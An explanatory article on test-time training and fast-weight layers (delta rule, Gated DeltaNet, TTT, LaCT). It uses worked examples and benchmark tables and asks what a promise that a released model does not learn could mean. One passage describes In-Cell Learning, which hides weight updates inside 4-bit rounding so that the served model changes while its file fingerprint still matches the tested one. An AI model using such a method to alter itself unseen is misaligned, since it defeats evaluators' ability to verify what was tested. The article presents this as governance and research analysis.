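# Test-time training and fast weights: can a model that updates itself while running be said not to learn?

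## What does it usually mean to say that a released model has stopped learning?

Test-time training is a group of techniques in which a neural network, while in use, changes some of its own weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes) using the input it is processing. In most AI systems, weights change only during training, which ends before the developer releases the model. Networks built for test-time training also have fast weights, which they rewrite as input arrives, so it is unclear what a developer would be promising by saying that such a system does not learn after release. For an ordinary network, the promise has a fairly plain meaning, which comes from how people build and train these systems.

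### Parameters, loss and one step of training

A neural network is a function that turns some numbers into others, using a further list of numbers called its parameters. Nearly all the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit in the network influences another. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

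*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) defines training as the repeated adjustment of parameters to minimize a loss function, which measures how wrong the output was as a single number. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two tokens that turn up, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had guessed evenly among four options each time.

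The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent, and a model with one weight is enough to show a step of it. Let the model multiply its input by $w$, and let $w = 2$. A training example has input 3 and correct answer 9. The model outputs 6, and with squared error as the loss, the loss is $(6 - 9)^2 = 9$. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes, here $2 \times (6 - 9) \times 3 = -18$. It is negative, so increasing $w$ would reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient by a small multiple called the learning rate:

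$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the new weight is $2 + 0.18 = 2.18$. The model now outputs 6.54 for the same input, and the loss is about 6.05. More steps on this example would move $w$ towards 3, where the loss is zero. A training step in a real network is the same, except that it updates all the weights at once, using a batch of examples.

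The forward pass runs the network to get an output. The backward pass then calculates the gradients, working from the loss back through the layers. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

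Developers train a language model in stages, first on a huge body of text and then with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights towards answers that people rate highly. They then save the weights to a file and release the model. After that, the weights are usually frozen. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

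### What still changes in a model with frozen weights

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay frozen, because its output also depends on the context. The context is the text the model is given, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents that the user or the software has pasted in. The memory features of commercial chatbots mostly work by changing the context. Transformer describes how Anthropic's Claude keeps notes about a user in a separate database and consults them as it would an attached file, without changing its weights.

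A transformer, the standard design for language models, uses attention to handle its context. Each attention layer multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices, set during training, to produce a key, a value and a query. The key acts as an address to store something under, the value is the content to store, and the query is the address to read from. To process a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. It turns these scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and outputs the average of those tokens' values, weighted by the proportions.

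Suppose that two tokens have keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and values 10 and 20, and that a later token sends the query $(2, 0)$. For simplicity, this example omits the later token's own key and value, and a scaling factor that real models apply. The scores are 2 and 0. Exponentiating them and dividing by the total gives proportions of about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer therefore outputs about 11.2, most of which comes from the first value because the query matched the first key.

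The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as a transformer generates text, so the software saves them instead of recalculating them for each new token. This temporary store is called the KV cache, and it grows with every token. In a model with seven billion weights and 32 layers, where each token's key and value in each layer have 4,096 numbers apiece, each token adds 262,144 numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 52 gigabytes, while the frozen weights take up 14.

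Recurrent networks, an older family that has recently returned in new forms, keep a hidden state instead of a list. The hidden state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the network updates after each token, using the previous state and the new input. Memory use stays constant however long the text is, but everything the network has read must fit into the same space, so details from early in a long text tend to get lost.

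Either kind of state lets a model pick things up from its input. A language model given six sentences in an invented notation, with translations, may well translate a seventh, though its training data contained nothing of the kind. This is called in-context learning, in which a model does better at a task because of examples in its input, with no change to the weights set in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated the ability in 2020. Since then developers have competed to lengthen the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about two million tokens, which Transformer equates to 25 novels.

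People disagree about how far this can go. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the optimists' case before arguing against it. An employee may need six months to become useful, so if six months of experience fit into a context window, perhaps nobody needs to update the weights. Patel replies that a KV cache cannot keep growing as a model learns from more and more users, and that whatever the model works out in its context is lost unless it somehow gets back into the weights. Both sides agree that when a session (one continuous use of the model from a fresh start) ends, the software can throw the cache away, and the next session begins from the same weights.

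### The weight-based view, and the promise that rests on it

In everyday technical speech, a released model has stopped learning because its weights have stopped changing. Transformer describes learning as "the thing that happens when a model updates its weights". Patel defines continual learning, which today's models are said to lack, as updating weights from deployment. In Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework*, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni credit language models with in-context learning and add that the models "remain largely static" once deployed. These two claims are consistent if learning means updating weights, although "in-context learning" then uses the word in a second sense.

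Some researchers who complain that models do not learn mean more by learning than weight changes. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) judge models against humans and animals, which observe, act, and control when they switch between the two. Even a model in training falls short of that standard, because people choose its data and run the whole process. Their paper still describes deployed systems in the usual way, with all learning done offline before deployment, as The Indian Express summarizes it in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

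If learning means changing the weights, a developer can easily promise that a released model won't learn. The developer stores the weights in a read-only file, publishes a fingerprint of it (a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes), and loads the same file onto every server.

Safety testers have good reason to want a model's weights to stay fixed after release. They spend weeks trying to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and if its weights later change, the results describe only what it could do on the day of the test. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece in Mint, says that evaluation can come before release because the weights will not change afterwards. Transformer notes that hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every user's feedback. Even well-meaning users could make it lose what it knew,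 because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Customers worry instead about where their data goes. Mint imagines a law firm whose model keeps adjusting its weights as it learns from the firm's legal opinions, its deals, and the changes that partners make to junior lawyers' drafts. A firm with a private copy of the model might want it for exactly that reason, but a firm that shares the model with other clients would be alarmed, because the model might use the firm's confidential work to answer a rival's question. Frozen weights prevent this, but the provider can still store the conversations and train its next model on them, and a promise about the running model does not cover those stored conversations.

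Providers also have a reason to want released models to keep learning. Patel estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI lab's computing power goes on inference, and argues that this is largely a waste for improving the model. Providers learn what people want the model for and which mistakes it makes only when it is in use, and at present none of that information reaches the weights. A no-learning guarantee would require the provider to go without what Patel considers its most valuable data.

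### Why a read-only file does not settle it

Making the weights file read-only does not guarantee that the weights stay fixed while the model runs. The server copies the weights from the file into memory and calculates with the copy, which the read-only setting does not protect.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) exploit this gap in *In-Cell Learning*. They note that a released model builds up benchmark reports, safety reviews and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of stored numbers. Any ordinary update produces a different file, so these checks have to be redone. Their method avoids this by using rounding. To save space, many developers release weights in 4-bit form, where each weight is one of only 16 codes, multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose the storable values near some weight are 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2. Anything between 0.05 and 0.15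 rounds to 0.1, so a server could calculate with 0.13 and the weight would still round to the code in the file. Liu and colleagues train a model to store new facts using only changes that rounding would remove. On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, two families of openly downloadable language models, they stored 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of real facts, and every weight under the constraint still rounded to its released code.

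So a served model can take in new knowledge through its weights while its official file stays bit-for-bit identical. Liu and colleagues write that the updated model is a different function from the released one, and they do not claim that the earlier validation carries over to it. One could dismiss this example as retraining with the changes stored in a separate file, since an operator had to choose the facts, run the training, and serve the result. A provider could also promise not to do that.

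In some architectures, running the model necessarily updates weights. These models have two kinds of weights. Slow weights are set by training before release and stored in the model file. Fast weights are rewritten by the network as it reads, using a rule that is part of its forward computation. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes test-time training layers that compress earlier tokens into fast weights. It also describes a later system, TTT-E2E, that updates parts of the model during use by next-token prediction, the same task language models perform in training. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one, and the small network changes its own weights whenever it receives surprising input.

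An operator cannot switch these updates off and keep the same model, just as the operator of a transformer cannot do without the KV cache. Like that cache, the fast weights can be reset to their starting values when a session ends. But the updates also resemble training, since several of these designs calculate a loss on the incoming text and take a gradient step, as in the one-weight example. The designer and the operator decide how long the changes last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that the traditional division between training and inference is dissolving into "a continuum of update timescales". A tester can confirm that the file on the server is the one she evaluated, but this check covers only the slow weights, and the network will still process the thousandth token of a conversation with different fast weights from those it used on the first.

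## How can a network store what it reads in a matrix of weights?

A matrix can work as a memory because, if it holds the right numbers, multiplying it by a vector that serves as an address gives another vector, the content stored at that address. A fast-weight layer builds such a matrix while it reads. Its slow weights turn each token into a key, a value and a query, as in ordinary attention. The layer uses the key and value to update the matrix, whose entries are the fast weights, and then multiplies the matrix by the query to get its output. The fast weights normally start at zero for each new text, and the model file does not contain them.

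### From two learning rates to linear attention

In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber trace the idea to 1981, when Christoph von der Malsburg described the strength of a connection as a slow weight multiplied by a fast one that depends on context. In a 1987 study of retraining, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection a slow and a fast weight, which were added together and had different learning rates. In papers from 1991 and 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber had one network rewrite the weights of another. Gradient descent trained the slow network, whose outputs set how the fast network's weights changed at each step of the input. Jimmy Ba and colleagues returned to fast weights in 2016 and pointed out that one version was related to attention.

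For linear attention the relation is exact, apart from a scaling step, as Schlag and colleagues showed. Ordinary attention turns its scores into proportions with a function called softmax. Without the softmax, the output for a query $q$ is

$$\sum_i v_i \,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q = W q$$

To calculate the left-hand side, the layer needs the whole KV cache. For the right-hand side it needs only $W$, so it can update $W$ after each token and throw the key and the value away:

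$$W \leftarrow W + v k^\top$$

Here $v k^\top$ is the outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $v$ times the $j$-th number of $k$. One way Schmidhuber's slow network changed the fast one was by adding outer products. Linear transformers, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to process long texts with less computation, turned out to be a design from the early 1990s.

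With the same keys, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the values 10 and 20, $W$ is a single row, $(10, 20)$, because each value is a single number. The query $(1, 0)$ returns 10 and the query $(0, 1)$ returns 20. The query $(2, 0)$ returns 20. Dividing that by the sum of the scores, which is 2, gives 10, compared with about 11.2 from softmax attention. Some linear attention layers keep a running sum of the keys for this division, but many recent ones skip the division.

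### Interference

Those two keys are at right angles, which is the easy case. Store 5 under the key $(1, 0)$, so that $W = (5, 0)$, and then store 1 under $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding gives

$$W = (5, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6,\ 0.8)$$

The key $(1, 0)$ now returns 5.6 instead of 5. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $5.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 4$, although the layer has just stored 1 there. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so reading with either key also adds 0.6 times the value stored under the other.

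The layer avoids all interference only if its keys are at right angles to one another, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. Schlag and colleagues derived this limit for linear transformers. With keys of 128 numbers, a common size, the layer can store at most 128 tokens without interference. Keys that are nearly at right angles still interfere, and the interference builds up. Two random 128-number keys of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.09, but after 10,000 random writes the unwanted contributions add up to roughly nine times the size of the value being read.

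Adding also makes it impossible to change a stored fact. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, give the example of an agent that sees a key placed in a pantry and later moved to a bedroom. A useful memory would then return only the bedroom, but a layer that adds both locations under the same address returns their sum.

### Writing only the error

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive write with the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. The layer reads what $W$ now returns for the key, subtracts that from the value it wants to store, and writes only the difference:

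$$W \leftarrow W + b\,(v - W k)\,k^\top$$

The network uses its slow weights to calculate a new write strength $b$, between 0 and 1, for each token. If the key has length 1, $b = 1$ replaces the old value completely and $b = 0$ leaves it unchanged.

In the example, $W = (5, 0)$ returns 3 for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ before the second write. The layer wants 1, so the error is $-2$. With $b = 1$,

$$W = (5, 0) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8,\ -1.6)$$

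The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ now returns $2.28 - 1.28 = 1$, as intended. But the correction also changed the value returned for the key $(1, 0)$ from 5 to 3.8.

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on the squared error of the read, as one line shows:

$$L(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W k - v \rVert^2 \;\Rightarrow\; W - b\,\nabla L(W) = W - b\,(W k - v)\,k^\top = W + b\,(v - W k)\,k^\top$$

The training step that moved a single weight from 2 to 2.18 was also a delta-rule write, with 3 as the key, 9 as the value, and $b = 0.02$. The gradient for a single matrix is so simple that the layer can find it without a backward pass, but the layer does need one when the inner memory is a network with several layers.

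The additive write is also a gradient step. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, derive it from a loss equal to minus the dot product of $v$ and $W k$. That loss has no minimum, so the layer keeps adding no matter how much it has already stored. A write can therefore qualify as a gradient step fairly easily, and whether either kind of write amounts to learning is a separate question.

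Another difference is that the right answer in ordinary training is the next token in the text, whereas in a delta-rule layer it is itself an output of the network, because the slow weights produce both the key and the value from the current token. During training, the outer loop passes the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss back through all the fast-weight updates to the slow weights, which come to produce keys, values and write strengths that help with later predictions.

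### What the delta rule cannot fix

The reading drifts from 5 to 3.8 because the layer makes each write only once, not because the matrix has run out of space. The matrix $(5, -2.5)$ returns 5 for the key $(1, 0)$ and 1 for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, and repeating the two writes in turn would bring $W$ closer and closer to it. A layer that reads a text once stops at $(3.8, -1.6)$. Space runs out with a third key. Once $W$ is $(5, -2.5)$, the key $(0, 1)$ reads $-2.5$ regardless of the value it should return, and changing that reading makes at least one of the others wrong.

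The order of the writes also matters. If the layer stores 1 under $(0.6, 0.8)$ first and then 5 under $(1, 0)$, it ends with $W = (5, 0.8)$. Reading with $(1, 0)$ then returns exactly 5, but reading with $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns 3.64 instead of 1. An additive memory would end up the same in either order. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) draws the same distinction, pointing out that each new write in a delta-rule network depends on the fast weights that earlier writes left behind.

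Information is hard to remove from fast weights because the matrix mixes together all the tokens the layer has seen. *TokenGate* (2026) presents a method for saving memory by dropping unimportant tokens from a prompt after a model has read them. The method works on the KV cache, where each token has its own entry, but it cannot prune fast weights this way. To remove one sentence from the fast weights, an operator would generally have to go back to a state from before that sentence and reprocess the text that followed it.

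### A gate for forgetting

A delta-rule write edits one association at a time. When a text moves from one subject to an unrelated one, the layer has no quick way to clear out the old contents. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting gate, a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole matrix before each write:

$$W \leftarrow \alpha W + b\,(v - \alpha W k)\,k^\top$$

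The slow weights calculate both $\alpha$ and $b$ from the current token. The layer follows the plain delta rule when $\alpha$ is close to 1 and wipes the memory when it is close to 0. In the two-key example, a gate of 0.5 at the second write gives $W = (2.2, -0.4)$. Reading with the new key still returns exactly 1, but the key that held 5 now returns 2.2. Mild decay also adds up, so a gate of 0.99 per token leaves only 37 per cent of a stored value after 100 tokens, even if nothing interferes with it.

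Yang and colleagues compared their design, Gated DeltaNet, with DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no gate, and with Mamba-2, which has a gate but only adds. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and had to find one item hidden in a long text. These are the percentages of correct answers at about 4,000 tokens:

| Design | Pass key | Number | Long random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
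| Mamba-2 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

The gate did some harm on the pass key, where DeltaNet still led at 8,000 tokens with 98.8 per cent against Gated DeltaNet's 91.8. The gate helped greatly with the number, but Gated DeltaNet's score still fell from 92.2 to 29.6 per cent when the text doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Later designs give the slow weights finer control over the same update. In Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, each coordinate of the key has its own rate of decay, so the layer can keep some parts of the matrix for a long time and clear others quickly. If all the rates are equal, KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, observed that $b$ still sets both how much old content to erase and how much new content to write, so they gave each its own gate. Among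 models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, theirs had the best overall results, ahead of KDA, Gated DeltaNet, and two generations of Mamba.

How much a network remembers can also depend on how its slow weights use the update rule. Kim and Kothari trained the slow weights of a finished DeltaNet further without changing its update rule. The training text described simulated worlds and included questions about facts it had last stated or changed at least 4,096 tokens earlier. The model's score at finding a single hidden item rose to 83.5 per cent, compared with 80.2 for a copy trained on the same descriptions without the questions. On a harder test, which requires facts scattered through about 8,000 tokens, the score doubled, but only from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. Kim and Kothari caution that practice at answering questions, rather than the delay, may explain part of the gain.

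### Released models that use these layers

Delta-rule layers took several years to reach large models. Each write depends on the one before, which makes the layers inefficient to train on graphics chips. According to Yang and colleagues, DeltaNet received little attention until a 2024 algorithm let developers train it on chunks of tokens in parallel. Since 2025, two of the best-known openly downloadable model families have adopted delta-rule layers.

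Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) mixes Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers. Qwen3.5 followed in 2026, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The smallest version has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers out of 24, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026), and the version with 397 billion parameters has 45 out of 60, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (August 2026), the Qwen team's own report, describes a newer model with the same ratio. It gives the gated delta rule as the Gated DeltaNet layer's update and says that linear attention "can be interpreted as a fast-weight memory".

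To test what the layers contribute, the Qwen team also trained three models of 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens each. The model with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers averaged 53.8 per cent over nine benchmarks, while the one with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9. The third, in which some layers could attend only to the latest 128 tokens, averaged 51.2. So developers have a reason to choose fast weights even when memory is not a constraint. The team kept full attention in every fourth layer because a memory of fixed size cannot retrieve individual tokens exactly.

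An operator could not simply remove the fast weights from a Qwen model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that taking the Gated DeltaNet layers out of Qwen3.5 multiplied its perplexity by more than 35,000, while taking out the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. Either removal ruins the model, though part of the gap must come from Qwen3.5 having three times as many Gated DeltaNet layers as attention layers.

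The other family is Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *Kimi Linear* (October 2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced KDA and released a 48-billion-parameter model that uses it in 20 of its 27 attention-type layers. The design cut the KV cache by up to 75 per cent, because the KDA layers don't need one. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, which keeps all 69 KDA layers, on 4 November.

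SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, lists 96 heads in each of K3's KDA layers. Each head is a separate copy of the mechanism with its own 128-by-128 matrix, so the 69 KDA layers hold about 109 million fast weights in total. The model rewrites these weights at every token, and they take up the same space after ten tokens as after a million, the longest text K3 accepts. The model file has about 26,000 parameters for each fast weight, so almost all of K3 stays fixed while it runs.

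Other developers use similar layers. GLM-5.3-Flash, another open model, uses KDA, according to Raschka. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models rely mostly on Mamba-2. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of the field, classes Mamba-2 as a fast-weight design even though it lacks the delta rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain fast weights.

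Moonshot offers K3 to the public through its apps and a paid interface for developers, which gives the company a reason to keep fast weights after a request ends. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a set of instructions or the files of a software project. Providers save the model's state at the end of that shared opening to avoid processing it again, a practice called prefix caching. With a KV cache, the software can keep the entries up to any token and drop the rest. It cannot cut a fast-weight matrix back to an earlier token, so it has to save whole copies at chosen points. Kimi's launch announcement (2026) says that KDA "poses new challenges for conventional prefix caching" and that the company wrote new software to handle it. Cached input costs $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. A later request can therefore reuse fast weights written during an earlier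 one, but only if it opens with the same text, and the saved matrix is the one the model would have built by reading that text again.

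## How does a layer train a small model inside itself while it reads?

A delta-rule layer takes a gradient step at every token, but it trains only a matrix, which can represent only linear relations between keys and values. If it returns 10 for one key and 20 for another, it must return 30 for their sum. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction with the test-time training (TTT) layer, which can train any small model, including a neural network. They argued that ordinary training already compresses a huge body of text into a fixed number of weights while capturing the relationships in it, so the same method should work for compressing what a model has read so far.

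### One step of the inner loop

A TTT layer contains an inner model $f$, whose weights $W$ are the layer's fast weights. Three matrices of slow weights, $K$, $V$ and $Q$, turn each token's vector $x$ into a key $Kx$, a value $Vx$ and a query $Qx$. The layer gives the key to the inner model and measures how far the answer is from the value:

$$\ell(W; x) = \lVert f(Kx; W) - Vx \rVert^2$$

It then takes one step of gradient descent on that loss:

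$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Finally, the layer runs the updated inner model on the query. The result, $f(Qx_t; W_t)$, is the layer's output for that token, and the rest of the network uses it like the output of an attention layer.

Sun and colleagues built two versions. In TTT-Linear, the inner model multiplies its input by a square matrix, which makes the layer closely related to DeltaNet. In TTT-MLP, the inner model is a small network of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and its middle layer is four times as wide as its input. Both versions normalize the inner model's output and then add the input back to it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters has about 3 million fast weights with TTT-Linear and about 25 million with TTT-MLP.

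### What each loop learns

The outer loop is ordinary training on next-token prediction. It sets $K$, $V$, $Q$, the rest of the network, the inner loop's starting weights $W_0$, and a vector from which the layer calculates the inner loop's learning rate for each token. The inner loop changes only $W$. A text of 2,048 tokens, which is a single example for the outer loop, is the inner loop's whole training set. The inner loop starts from the same $W_0$ for every text, so nothing it learned from the previous text remains. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), all the layers write to one shared set of fast weights, but the outer loop still learns the starting values and the step sizes.

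The model file of a TTT network therefore does contain values for the fast weights, but only the starting ones.

As in a delta-rule network, the outer loop's gradient passes back through every inner update. Because those updates are themselves gradient steps, researchers call this taking gradients of gradients. In the one-weight model from the beginning, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 and a target of 9 moved the weight from 2 to 2.18, which gave an output of 6.54 for the input 3. A learning rate of 0.02 would have moved the weight to 2.36 and the output to 7.08. With the original learning rate and a target of 10, the output would have been 6.72. If a higher output improves the network's prediction of the next token, the outer loop will increase the learning rate and change $V$ so that it produces a larger target. This works even through a long chain of inner steps, because each step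 is made of ordinary arithmetic that software can differentiate.

The inner loop gets better at its own task, even though the outer loop favours accurate storage only as far as it helps with prediction. In a model with 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues found that one step reduced the inner loss on the current token, though never to zero. The further the layer had read, the more its current weights outperformed $W_0$.

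### Why the layer groups its updates

As with the delta rule, each inner step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the basic layer is slow on graphics chips. Sun and colleagues therefore put tokens into groups of 16. The layer calculates all 16 gradients in parallel, using the weights from the end of the previous group, and then applies them in order. Each token still reads from weights that include every earlier update.

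A layer that processes tokens in groups doesn't correct for interference between tokens in the same group. In the earlier example, a delta-rule layer stored 5 under the key $(1, 0)$ and then 1 under $(0.6, 0.8)$. It ended with $W = (3.8, -1.6)$, which returned the second value exactly. If both tokens are in the first group and $W$ starts at zero, the layer calculates both errors with $W$ still at zero. It therefore writes both values in full and ends with $(5.6, 0.8)$, with the same interference as an additive memory. When the whole text is one group, the simplest TTT layer is the same as linear attention, as Sun and colleagues proved.

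In models with 125 million parameters, splitting one group of 2,048 tokens into groups of 16 reduced perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other change the team made. Smaller groups reduced perplexity further but ran more slowly.

The team also rearranged the arithmetic so that the layer can calculate a group's outputs and final weights without forming the weights in between. This made training more than five times faster. When such a layer reads a prompt, most of the successive versions of $W$ therefore never exist in memory, so an auditor could not record them but could recalculate them from the model file and the prompt.

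### The 2024 results, and two later checks

Sun and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and compared them with a transformer and Mamba, a leading recurrent network at the time. On texts of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear did about as well as both. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions beat Mamba for the same amount of computation.

The models were compared on books cut into stretches of 32,000 tokens. Later tokens should be easier to predict because the model has more context, and the transformer's perplexity kept falling through the whole stretch. Mamba's stopped falling after 16,000 tokens, but TTT-Linear's and TTT-MLP's continued to fall. With computation held equal, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear on short texts and better on long ones, as one would expect if the larger memory helps only when there is enough information to store in it.

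TTT-MLP, however, was much slower than expected from its operation count, because its many fast weights have to move between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. Sun and colleagues left open whether any inner model more complex than a matrix would be worth the extra time.

Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, report discouraging results so far for inner models more complex than a matrix. They wrote software for swapping the parts of a TTT layer one at a time, and compared the variants in models of 160 and 410 million parameters. A single nonlinear function in the inner model helped, as did a small initial learning rate and gradual decay of the weights. Deeper inner networks tended to do worse because the numbers inside them grew too large. The best combination, trained on 100 billion tokens with up to 1.45 billion parameters, performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet,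 whose fast weights are a plain matrix. However, these models were trained on stretches of 4,000 tokens, and TTT-MLP had shown its advantage only on much longer ones.

A trained model can depend heavily on its inner loop. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, ran two released TTT-Linear models on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, resetting the fast weights every 2,048 tokens. With all updates switched off, perplexity rose from 12.77 to 54.18 in the model with 760 million parameters and from 11.34 to 50.56 in the one with 1.3 billion. Removing the fast-weight layers similarly ruined Qwen3.5.

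Hu also removed just the part of each update that comes from the inner model's current prediction, which in the delta rule turns a write into a correction. Perplexity rose by only about 3 per cent, so on this text the models relied heavily on writing and very little on correcting. That may be partly because the test was not designed to include facts that change. The rest of the update also still depended on the current fast weights, through the normalization step.

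### Updating once every few thousand tokens

Groups of 16 tokens are still far too small for a modern chip. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that TTT layers often used less than 5 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The chip must fetch the fast weights from memory before calculating with them, and if it processes only a few tokens per fetch, it spends most of its time waiting. For a 64-by-64 inner matrix and 16 tokens, the paper's formula gives about 11 operations per byte moved, while Nvidia's H100 chip could do about 290 in the time it takes to move a byte. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix and 2,048 tokens would give about 410, enough to keep the chip busy.

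A design called LaCT updates its fast weights only after reading at least 2,048 tokens, and in some tasks as many as a million. It adds up the losses of all the tokens in this chunk, takes one gradient step, and rescales the weights so that repeated updates cannot make them grow without limit. LaCT used up to 70 per cent of the chip's computing capacity, which made much larger memories practical. Its fast weights could equal 40 per cent or more of a model's parameters, compared with 0.1 to 5 per cent in earlier designs.

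The drawback is that the layer ignores the order of tokens within a chunk. In a language model, the layer also has to read each chunk with the weights from before that chunk, so that early tokens don't have access to later ones. The fast weights therefore contain nothing about the most recent text, which can be thousands of tokens long. LaCT compensates with ordinary attention over a sliding window, so it keeps a small KV cache beside its fast weights.

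The 2026 conference version of *Test-Time Training Done Right* reports tests on images, text and video. In one, a model with 312 million parameters, 84 million of them fast weights, was given photographs of an object and drew it from new angles. It read 48 photographs in 1.4 seconds and then drew 38.7 views a second, compared with 16.1 seconds and 2.3 views a second for a model with full attention. The pictures were of similar quality. Once the model has read the photographs, it stops updating and draws every view with fixed weights. Each use therefore repeats, on a small scale, the usual sequence of training a model and then running it with its weights frozen.

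On texts of 32,768 tokens, LaCT models with 760 million and 3 billion parameters predicted late tokens better than DeltaNet models with the same sliding window. The team also converted an existing video generator with 14 billion parameters by replacing its attention layers with LaCT layers and windows, then training it further. *Select-TTT* (2026) lists expensive training from scratch and slow token-by-token updates as two barriers to using TTT in large language models. The converted video generator suggests that developers can sometimes avoid training from scratch.

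### Restoring token-by-token settings

LaCT was fragile on texts longer than those it had trained on. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) traces this weakness to detail that LaCT discards by making a single update per chunk. In many TTT designs, the slow weights give each token its own step size, decay rate, and momentum setting, which controls how much earlier updates carry forward. LaCT keeps each token's step size but averages the momentum settings over the chunk.

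The proposed replacement, E²-TTT, applies every token's own settings and still updates once per chunk. Decay alone is enough to show how. Suppose a chunk has three tokens whose updates are $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$, and that the layer halves the old weights before adding each one. Going through them in turn gives

$$W_3 = 0.125\,W_0 + 0.25\,G_1 + 0.5\,G_2 + G_3$$

The layer calculates all three updates from the weights at the start of the chunk, so it can calculate them in parallel. The multipliers are single numbers, which the layer can compute in advance with little computation. It can then combine the updates and multipliers in one operation to get exactly the weights that three successive steps would have produced.

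The table shows the percentage of pass keys that models with 1.3 billion parameters found in texts of increasing length. All the models were trained on stretches of roughly 2,000 tokens. The second row is the new architecture with LaCT's update rule, and the third is E²-TTT with its decay and momentum settings averaged over each chunk.

| Update rule | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
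| LaCT | 100.0 | 81.0 | 37.4 | 3.0 |
| LaCT's rule, new architecture | 99.8 | 99.2 | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| E²-TTT, averaged settings | 25.2 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| E²-TTT | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.6 |

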